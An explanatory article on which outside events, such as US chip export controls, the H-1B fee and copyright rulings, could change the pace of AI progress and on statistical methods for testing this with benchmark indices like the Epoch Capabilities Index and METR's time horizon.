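# Which Outside Events Change the Pace of AI Progress, and How to Test Them

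## What it means for an outside event to change the pace of AI progress

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which AI systems gain ability. Researchers usually track it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An outside event is something that happens to AI developers but does not result from their own progress, such as a government banning the sale of a chip, a regulator blocking a product, or an earthquake stopping a factory. Developers need chips, money, staff and legal permission to work, so an event that cuts off one of these could slow them down. Some people argue that a shortage can also speed developers up by forcing them to find more efficient methods.

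US export controls are the most disputed example. In October 2022 the US government barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and has changed the rules several times since. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) credits such restrictions with giving the US a commanding lead in key parts of the competition. According to The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026), Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, spent years warning that the controls had backfired. An Asia Society essay counters that China has sought self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, so the controls cannot have created that ambition.

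Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls clearly accelerated China's push to make its own chips. That may well be right, but a country can build more chip plants while its AI models fall further behind. The Asia Society essay points out that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had to cap new sign-ups for a coding product because its servers could not handle the demand, but a shortage of servers for customers doesn't measure how capable the company's models are either.

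Benchmark scores measure AI progress more directly, and in China they have kept rising. On a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, the best Chinese model in November 2023, Yi-34B, scored 117. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157. The best American models on those dates scored 126 and 162. The best Chinese score rose by 40 points under the controls, and the gap with the best American score shrank from nine points to five, which looks like a failure of the policy.

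The rising line doesn't show whether the controls slowed Moonshot down or sped it up. Without them, Moonshot might have reached 165 by July 2026, in which case they slowed it down. But if scarcity pushed Chinese developers towards better methods, Moonshot might have reached only 150 without the controls. We also can't compare the line with earlier progress, because Epoch AI's data start in January 2023 and the first Chinese model in them dates from June of that year, eight months after the controls began.

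### Causes and comparisons

The counterfactual is the value that a measure of AI progress would have had without the event. Nobody can observe the score that Chinese developers would have reached with free access to Nvidia's chips, so an analyst has to estimate it from other data.

An event is exogenous if AI progress did not cause its timing or its strength, and endogenous if progress at least partly caused either. An earthquake that stops a chip plant in Taiwan is exogenous. The US rule of April 2025 on the H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, is endogenous. Brookings describes it as a response to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models ran well on that chip and had come close to American models in performance that January. If governments tighten the rules whenever Chinese models have just done unusually well, progress will tend to look disappointing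 in the months after a rule even if the rule does nothing. The controls of October 2022 are a mixed case. They came before ChatGPT, so the boom of 2023 cannot have caused them, but officials aimed them at Chinese AI, presumably because they expected it to advance.

A confounder is something that affects both the event and the outcome, or happens at the same time as the event, so that an analyst can mistake its effect for the event's. DeepSeek-V3 came out on December 26, 2024 and scored 133 on Epoch AI's scale. DeepSeek-R1, released 25 days later, scored 140. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, a technique OpenAI had brought to market in September 2024. An analyst testing the effect of a chip rule from the turn of that year would find a jump of nearly seven points that the rule did not cause. Slower confounders are harder to spot. *A Rosetta Stone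 for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that training compute (the number of operations used to train a model) has grown as methods have improved, which makes it hard to tell how much of any gain came from each.

Identification means the assumptions and comparisons that let an analyst attribute a change to one cause rather than others. For example, comparing Chinese and American developers identifies the effect of chip controls only if the gap between them would have stayed the same without the controls, and only if the controls did not affect American developers. Both assumptions may be false, but stating them lets readers challenge them.

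### Level, slope and delay

"Slowed down" can mean several things. Suppose the best score is 150 on the day of an event and has been climbing by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since September 2024. The table shows how the score would change under five assumptions.

| What the event does | Same day | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
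| Nothing | 150 | 153.5 | 164 | 178 |
| Lowers the level by 5 points | 145 | 148.5 | 159 | 173 |
| Lowers the slope from 14 to 10 points a year | 150 | 152.5 | 160 | 170 |
| Holds back releases for 3 months while research goes on | 150 | 150, then 153.5 | 164 | 178 |
| Stops all work for 3 months | 150 | 150 | 160.5 | 174.5 |

A drop in level has its full effect at once, but the effect of a drop in slope is nearly invisible at first and keeps growing. A drop in slope that leaves progress one point behind the earlier trend after three months leaves it eight points behind after two years. An analyst who checks early could easily call such an event harmless.

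A three-month delay can take two forms, which look the same until the three months are over. If a regulator holds back a finished model while its developer continues research, the line goes flat and then jumps back to where it would have been. If all work stops, every later model arrives three months late, which on a straight trend is the same as a permanent loss of 3.5 points. A real series can also combine a jump with a new slope, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for both when it fitted separate lines to reasoning models and their predecessors.

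### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks make poor yardsticks over several years. New models soon score close to 100% on the old tests, and old models score close to zero on the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues worked out the basic formula, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* still uses:

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

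Each model has a capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty in the same units. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and it gives one half when capability equals difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply the expected score changes around that point.

The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its expected score is σ(0.08 × 4.6), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6), or 72%, on ARC-AGI. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

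Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from a table of benchmark results, without using release dates or compute figures. This is an advantage for testing outside events, because no trend is built into the scale. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales the other scores relative to them.

The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's score may shift as new results come in, even if its own results stay the same. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, whose newest entries date from December 2025, and 146.5 in the September 2026 data. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about seven weeks of progress, though the model had not changed. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, from 159.3 to 165.8, covers five and a half months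 of progress. A point also may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, because the S-shaped curve is an assumption. A different curve could fit the results about as well while stretching one part of the scale and compressing another. The ranking of models would barely change, but a modest change in the slope of the trend might disappear.

### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes human working time as its unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person anything from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on each one and recorded every run as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model the researchers fitted a curve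 to that decline:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. On a chart, h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. With natural logarithms and β equal to 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on two in three one-hour tasks and one in three four-hour tasks.

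Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds. These figures measure the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it much faster than people do.

Analysts take the logarithm of the horizon, which turns its steady doubling into a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. They trust the slope more than any single model's figure, because an easy or hard batch of tasks shifts every model's figure in the same direction. One of the main authors later complained, in a note for METR (2026), that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The best models have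 reached that range, so the horizon is not much use for judging the latest events.

### Four ways to estimate the counterfactual

An interrupted time series needs only the affected group. The analyst fits a line to the scores before a known date and measures how far the later scores depart from it:

score = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the event

The term "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, and "time since the event" stays at 0 until the event happens, so c is the change in level and d is the change in slope. The design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed it on that date, which is hard to guarantee in AI. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models rises 6 points a year and reaches about 138 when extended to August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month and scored 150, most likely because of a new technique rather than an outside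 event. The test is even less reliable when the date is left open. When Ho and colleagues had a program look for breaks in simulated data that had none, it reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average.

An event study estimates how the outcome in each month or quarter around an event differs from a reference period, usually the last one before the event. The estimates show whether an effect grew or faded, and whether the outcome was already changing before the event. The method assumes that nobody reacted early and that, without the event, later periods would have looked like the reference period, apart from any trend the analyst has allowed for. Flat estimates before the event make these assumptions more plausible but cannot prove them.

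Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group that the event did not affect. For example, if Chinese models gain 9 points in the year before a rule and 12 in the year after, while American models gain 11 and then 16, the Chinese gain grew by 3 points and the American gain by 5. The estimated effect of the rule is therefore −2 points a year. This works only if the two gains would have grown by the same amount without the rule, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. The assumption is doubtful when one group leads and the other follows, because a follower who can read the leader's papers and download open models may speed up more than the leader even without the rule. In that case, the rule slowed Chinese progress by more than the estimate suggests.

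Synthetic control builds a comparison group by weighting several unaffected developers or countries. In late April 2026, DeepSeek's newest model scored 149.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and a model from the French developer Mistral scored 142.5. A mix of 42% OpenAI and 58% Mistral would have matched DeepSeek that week. Because a single week is easy to match, the design needs a mix that tracks the affected developer over a long period before the event. It also assumes that the mix would have kept tracking that developer without the event, and that the event did not affect any developer in the mix.

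### Recurring obstacles

Economists usually apply these designs to many workers, firms or towns, but AI has only a handful of frontier developers. Epoch AI's trend since September 2024 is based on 13 models from three companies, ten of them from OpenAI. Events also happen close together. Epoch AI lists three technical changes that arrived within the same few months of 2024. The effect of an outside event in those months would have been as hard to isolate as the effect of any one of those changes.

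The effect of an event is hard to date because developers may respond before it happens, and their scores may not change until long after. DeepSeek reportedly stockpiled Nvidia chips before the restrictions took effect, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. Chips that a developer already owns keep working after a ban, which can delay the effect on scores by a year or more, and the delay varies between developers.

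A comparison group is unreliable if the event affects it too. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot and other Chinese developers trained their models on millions of exchanges with American models. If that is true, American progress directly raises Chinese scores, and a rule that slowed American developers would slow Chinese developers too.

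Benchmark makers write new tests as the old ones become too easy for models, and they tend to focus on skills that models are just learning, lately mathematics and programming. An index of benchmark scores can then start rising faster partly because its mix of tests has changed.

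## Candidate events and the inputs they act on

Developers build models from five inputs: computing power for the final training run, computing power for experiments, researchers, data, and the money that buys the rest. If an event barely changes any of them, there is not much point in testing it.

### What each input contributes

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as a matter of "effective compute":

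effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency rises when a given capability takes fewer operations to reach. A developer that uses five times as many operations, with methods that need only a third as many for the same result, has 15 times as much effective compute. Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, so the share of growth that comes from better algorithms is:

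log(yearly gain in efficiency) ÷ [log(yearly gain in efficiency) + log(yearly growth in training compute)]

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. Estimates of the gain in efficiency vary much more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list figures from threefold to tenfold a year, and Ho and colleagues arrived at sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold, but it tracks how quickly developers learn to match an existing capability with less compute, which may be easier than reaching it first. With fivefold growth in training compute, the formula gives these shares:

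| Yearly gain in efficiency | Share from algorithms | Share from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 41% | 59% |
| 6x | 53% | 47% |
| 10x | 59% | 41% |
| 16x | 63% | 37% |
| 60x | 72% | 28% |

In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress, and training compute and data for the rest.

The figure for training compute is also uncertain, because developers have published little about it since 2024. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that outside estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. If training compute actually grew threefold a year, a sixfold gain in efficiency would account for 62% of progress instead of 53%. There is no comparable estimate for data. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, but Cunningham and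 colleagues found hardly any figures on what developers spend on them.

We can't infer from these shares what would happen if one input stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the gain from better methods appears only in large training runs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress. If they are right, a cut in compute would slow progress by more than we would estimate from the table.

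### Where better algorithms come from

Researchers find better algorithms by testing ideas, and these tests use most of the computing power devoted to research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. A developer that loses a tenth of its chips can therefore protect its next model by cancelling experiments, and the damage may show up only in later models.

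How much researchers matter relative to experiments is uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the labour alone would then speed up software progress by 46%. Company budgets suggest a smaller weight for labour. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's share of that budget equals its exponent. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, which implies a weight of 0.28 for staff. The same calculation gives 0.25 for MiniMax and at most 0.41 for Anthropic, whose staff figure includes other costs. Some of those staff aren't researchers, so the budgets give only a rough estimate, but a range of 0.25 to 0.55 seems fair.

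AI models now do part of AI researchers' work, which makes AI progress one of its own inputs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the speed-up could be anything from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Tadepalli objects that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and estimates that AI's share is below half when this compute is counted separately. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

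Funding for AI also comes mostly from AI's own success. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that revenue from models pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues say developers' budgets still depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue, but those expectations also depend on how well the models perform.

### Four screening questions

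Four questions help to sort the candidates before any statistical work:

1. Does the event change an input by a large fraction?
2. Would the effect reach released models within the period observed?
3. Was the timing independent of AI progress?
4. Did the event hit some developers and spare others?

Converting a change in compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index helps answer the first question. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure from Epoch AI's work, a gain of about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. A one-off 10% cut in compute would lower the score by 0.7 points, which is 18 days of progress at 14 points a year. Halving compute would lower it by 4.5 points, or about four months of progress. Even that drop is smaller than the width of the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5. The conversion is rough. If training compute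 grows fivefold and efficiency threefold each year, it predicts a gain of nearly 18 points a year, but Epoch AI observed 14.

A shock to the whole market may also not affect the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If supply fell by a tenth, these developers could outbid other buyers and keep increasing their compute.

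Reserves matter for the second question. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year. Without any revenue, the cash would cover more than three years of spending at that rate, but only about 15 months if spending kept growing fourfold a year. A test that looked at the six months after a freeze in investment could therefore easily miss its effect.

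Here is how the candidates do on all four questions:

| Event | Large change in an input? | Reaches released models in time? | Timing independent of AI progress? | Hits some and spares others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Yes: chips in China | Yes, but stockpiles delay it | Partly in 2022; no in April 2025 | Yes: Chinese developers |
| Loss of access to a model | For its users, yes; for most frontier developers, no | Only if it lasts | Depends on the reason | Yes: one country or one company's customers |
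| Regulation | Rarely; most rules add paperwork | Quickly for release dates, slowly for abilities | Mostly no | Partly; many firms sell one model everywhere |
| Chip and energy supply | Only if severe or long | After months | Yes for earthquakes; no for the 2026 shortage | Weakly; developers share suppliers |
| Funding | Possibly all of them | Slowly, because of reserves | Rarely | Partly; Google can pay from its profits |
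| Immigration rules | No | After years | Yes | Weakly |
| Tax rules | Probably not; loss-making firms owe little tax | After a year or more | Yes | Partly; firms with taxable profits |
| Court rulings on training data | Not so far | Often only after appeals | Mostly | Weakly; precedents reach other firms |
| Releases by rivals | Yes: methods and money | Within months | Not for the field as a whole | Weakly; everyone can see them |

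Immigration rules, tax rules and court rulings fail on size, and funding and most regulation fail on independence. An earthquake would pass on independence but would leave few untouched developers for comparison. The 2026 shortage also leaves too few untouched developers, and it is not independent because demand for AI helped to cause it. A short loss of access fails because it ends too soon to affect a new model, although researchers may still learn something from it about the people who used the old one. The export controls of October 2022 come closest to passing, but their independence is doubtful.

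### Immigration: the H-1B fee

On September 19, 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new petition to bring in a worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. The order took effect two days later. It focused on outsourcing firms that replace American workers, so AI progress probably did not determine its timing.

The fee probably had little effect on leading AI developers. The immigration service said in October that the fee did not apply to people changing their status inside the US, so many foreign graduates of American universities are exempt. Where it does apply, $100,000 is small compared with a top AI researcher's pay. Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion on staff and other costs in 2025. Paying the fee for a thousand hires from abroad, surely far more than it made, would have added about 3%.

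Even a much larger effect would be hard to find in model scores. If developers lost 10% of their researchers, the weights above imply that software progress would slow by 2.6% to 5.6%. Since algorithms contribute 40% to 80% of all progress, the index would rise about 0.1 to 0.6 points less per year. Frontier developers' staff has been growing two- to threefold a year, so a 10% loss equals five to eight weeks of normal hiring.

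There seems to be no study yet of the fee's effect on AI researchers. One could compare job candidates abroad, whose hiring triggered the fee, with similar graduates already in the US, whose hiring did not, and track where both groups went to work. Leading American developers have offices in London, so some candidates may have joined the same company outside the US. The bigger loss might be students who decide to train and settle elsewhere, but their absence would take years to affect a model.

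### Copyright rulings

Developers train models on books, articles and websites that other people own, and a court could in principle bar them from using much of that material. So far, US courts have done more to raise its price than to restrict its use. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case but warned that such training would often be illegal.

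Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. That was about 15% of its spending in 2025 but only two weeks of its compute bill in late 2026. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, but not its models. In September 2026 a US appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the judges distinguished that tool from generative AI.

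The dates of these rulings depend on court schedules, so they are fairly independent of AI progress, even though the authors sued because the models had become valuable. It is hard to find developers that a ruling doesn't affect, because all of them can see their own risk in a decision against one company and may sign licences well before an appeal ends. Differences between countries don't help much, because a developer can train a model where the law is lenient and sell it elsewhere. Getty Images, for example, dropped its training claim against Stability AI in London for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

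The effect of an order to delete existing models, or to stop training on unlicensed data, would depend on how much data contributes to progress, which is less well known than the contribution of any other input.

### Releases by rivals

A competitor's release can be an outside event for a single company, changing its budget, its priorities and the methods it knows. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, on a date Google did not choose, and Google had to react. It launched its own chatbot, Bard, the following March and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. DeepSeek-R1 was a more direct shock to other developers in January 2025, because DeepSeek published the model's weights and a description of how it trained them.

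R1's release is not exogenous for the field as a whole, because it is part of the progress the analyst wants to explain. R1 also grew out of earlier progress. Four months earlier, OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, and other developers were already pursuing the same idea. If scores rose faster after R1, the cause could be R1 or the research trend that produced it. If another company would have published the same method four months after R1, then R1 brought the gain forward by at most four months.

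Release dates can mislead as well. In December, OpenAI announced that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, would arrive around the end of January. It then released the model 11 days after R1, so the dates alone make it look like a response to R1.

Denain and Wu looked for signs of copying in company budgets. Developers that learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, leaving a larger share of their research compute for final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and with only three companies the evidence is inconclusive. Epoch AI notes that leading developers also copy from smaller ones.

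A test of R1's effect would have to compare companies that differed in what they could learn from it. OpenAI and Google already had reasoning models in January 2025, while Meta and Mistral had not released any, so R1 should have helped Meta and Mistral more. But they might have caught up without R1, since they already knew from OpenAI's first reasoning model what kind of model to build.

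## Two speed-ups in measured progress, in 2024 and 2025, and their suspected causes

Measured AI progress has sped up at least once since 2023, and probably twice. In 2024, the best benchmark scores began to rise about twice as fast as before. Progress in Anthropic's models seems to have sped up again from late 2025. Researchers mostly credit new training methods and help from AI, rather than outside events. An analyst who tests the effects of outside events without accounting for these speed-ups will attribute them to whichever law or chip rule took effect around the same time.

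### The break of 2024

In statistics, a break is a date when a trend changes slope or level. Ho and colleagues used a program to search for one in the capability scores of frontier models. The program fitted two straight lines and picked the switching date that gave the best fit, April 2024. The best score rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 units a year after it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so the slopes equal about 8 and 16 ECI points a year.

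Epoch AI also dates the break in the ECI to April 2024 and puts the speed-up at 90%. For METR's time horizon, it found a smaller speed-up, of 40%, later that year, in October. Kwa and colleagues had seen signs that the horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to four during 2024, which would be a speed-up of 75%.

The slope before the break depends on very few models. In Epoch AI's table, only two models set a record between January 2023 and March 2024. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 almost a year later. By the end of 2024, the record had risen by nearly another 16 points. GPT-4 had been far ahead of its rivals (Claude 2 scored 119 in July 2023), so other developers spent a year catching up while the record barely rose. Some of the speed-up may be the end of that pause.

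### Eight curves and four measures

In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI tested which of eight kinds of curve best predicts scores that were not used to fit it. The eight were a single straight line, a line with a break at the best-fitting date, separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and five curves that bend upwards, the steepest of which reaches infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve can almost always fit past scores better, so a good fit is weak evidence for a curve. Epoch AI therefore used expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, predicted the scores for the following six months and measured the typical error. It then added one more observation and repeated this until the data ran out. Epoch AI chose the curve with the smallest average error and checked whether dropping a single model, or a tenth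 of the days, would change the choice.

Epoch AI ran this comparison on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, which tests how well models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. On the first three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when Epoch AI accounted for companies now releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress.

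This is better evidence of a speed-up than the two fitted lines of Ho and colleagues, but it doesn't establish when the speed-up happened. On each measure, several of the gradually bending curves predicted almost as well as the best model. If progress sped up gradually, it makes little sense to ask what happened in April 2024. The best model may also have benefited from hindsight. Cross-validation penalises curves that are too flexible, but it doesn't correct for the decision to give reasoning models their own line, which hardly anyone would have thought of in June 2024.

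A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on that situation. The other explanation is that the WeirdML index covers only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so even a real break might not show up.

### Reasoning models as the suspected cause

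Every model that set a record after October 2024 in Ho and colleagues' data is a reasoning model, so reasoning is the obvious suspected cause of the 2024 speed-up. The dates don't quite match, however, because OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of these models, on September 12, 2024, five months after the fitted break.

The mismatch is weaker evidence than it looks. A fit that requires the two lines to meet cannot show a sudden jump, so it may place the bend too early. If scores had risen by 6 points a year until mid-September 2024, jumped by 3.3 points, and then risen by 14 points a year, the second line extended backwards would cross the first in mid-April. o1-preview beat the previous record by 2.9 points, which is about the size of the jump in this example.

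However, the previous record also came after April. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, scored 132.3 in May 2024, four points more than OpenAI's GPT-4o from the same month. The interval for Gemini's score runs from 125 to 134, so the gain may be noise. If the gain is real, part of the speed-up came before reasoning models and must have had another cause.

The label "reasoning" also covers several changes. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers let models use more computing power while answering, trained them more heavily with reinforcement learning (which rewards successful attempts), and had them write out intermediate steps. These changes largely came in the same models, so we cannot separate their effects from a series of benchmark scores.

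Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and the three measures that sped up concentrate on those subjects. Progress in writing, legal advice or scientific judgement may therefore not have sped up nearly as much.

### A possible flaw in both main measures

The ECI and the time horizon both show a speed-up in 2024, which looks like independent confirmation. But Ho and colleagues found that one measure largely predicts the other. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both scores and used the rest for validation:

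time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The fit explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. According to this formula, the slopes of 0.352 and 0.689 correspond to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months, compared with Kwa and colleagues' estimates of seven and four months. The two measures are nearly interchangeable, so the second adds little new evidence, and they would agree even if both exaggerated progress for the same reason.

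Both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, and developers train their models on tasks of the same kind. A model can therefore get much better at these tasks without improving as much at work that a computer can't mark. Both measures also assume an S-shaped curve, and if that shape is wrong, it could put a false bend in both trends.

To rule this out, researchers would need a long series of scores on skills that developers do not train for. WeirdML comes closest, but it starts too late. The 2024 speed-up is probably real for tasks that a computer can mark, but it remains unproven for other tasks.

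### How often a search finds a break that isn't there

The Chow test, a standard way to check for a break, compares the errors around one line with the errors around two. With n models, it calculates

F = [(S₁ − S₂) ÷ 2] ÷ [S₂ ÷ (n − 4)]

where S₁ is the sum of squared errors around a single line and S₂ is the sum around separate lines before and after the date. Suppose there are 20 models, and a second line cuts the squared errors from 100 to 60. Then F is 20 ÷ 3.75, or 5.3. If the analyst chose the date in advance, chance alone would push F above 3.6 only about one time in 20, so 5.3 is good evidence of a break.

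Analysts who don't know the date of a break can run the test at every possible date and keep the largest F. But the largest of many values will exceed 3.6 by chance far more often than one time in 20. They can estimate how often by running the same scan on artificial series that have no break. Each series is the single line plus errors resampled from the real data. If 150 out of 1,000 artificial series produce an F of 5.3 or more, an F of 5.3 in the real data is weak evidence of a break.

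Jaffe and Sherburn used a scan of this kind in *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well models choose experiments in AI research. The scan placed a break in December 2025, and the models' efficiency with experimental compute has doubled about every three months since then. Resampling helps avoid mistaking noise for a break, but it cannot identify what caused a real one.

The program that Ho and colleagues used had no such safeguard. It reported an acceleration whenever the second slope was at least twice the first. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a real doubling within two to three months if all models sped up. Its false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period.

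An alarm from such a program is therefore only weak evidence of a doubling. Suppose an analyst gives a doubling a 25% chance beforehand, and the program always detects a real one. After an alarm, the chance rises to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.38), or 47%. The real data didn't trigger the alarm, because the second slope was 1.95 times the first. Ho and colleagues recommend using the program to flag possible accelerations for closer study, not to prove them.

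### Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025

The evidence for the more recent speed-up comes from one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

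METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes. Most of those benchmarks are internal, and few benchmarks link the internal ones to the public ones, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The data include models that Anthropic never released, which METR could date by the day most employees gained access to them.

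The estimates compare progress since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 until then:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

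The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produce the range from 1.1, which would be almost no speed-up, to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

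METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Todd, writing about Anthropic's gains earlier in 2026, suggested a simpler explanation, that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may just have caught up. In November 2025 its best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was four points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If the frontier kept to a trend of 15 points a year, closing a gap of that size within a year would raise Anthropic's gain to 19 points, which would look like a speed-up of 1.3 times.

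Public scores from other companies don't show a doubling either. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and the best American model scored 162 in July 2026. That is 8 points in eight months, or 12 a year. New results can shift a score by about two points, so the true rate could be as low as 9 or as high as 15. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the whole period since September 2024, and a doubling would be 28. Anthropic may have sped up a great deal without the public frontier doing the same.

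The time horizon is too imprecise to settle the matter. Understanding AI notes that METR's February 2026 interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

### Training compute, staff and AI assistance

METR is confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the speed-up, but it is less certain about staff growth. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now try far more of them.

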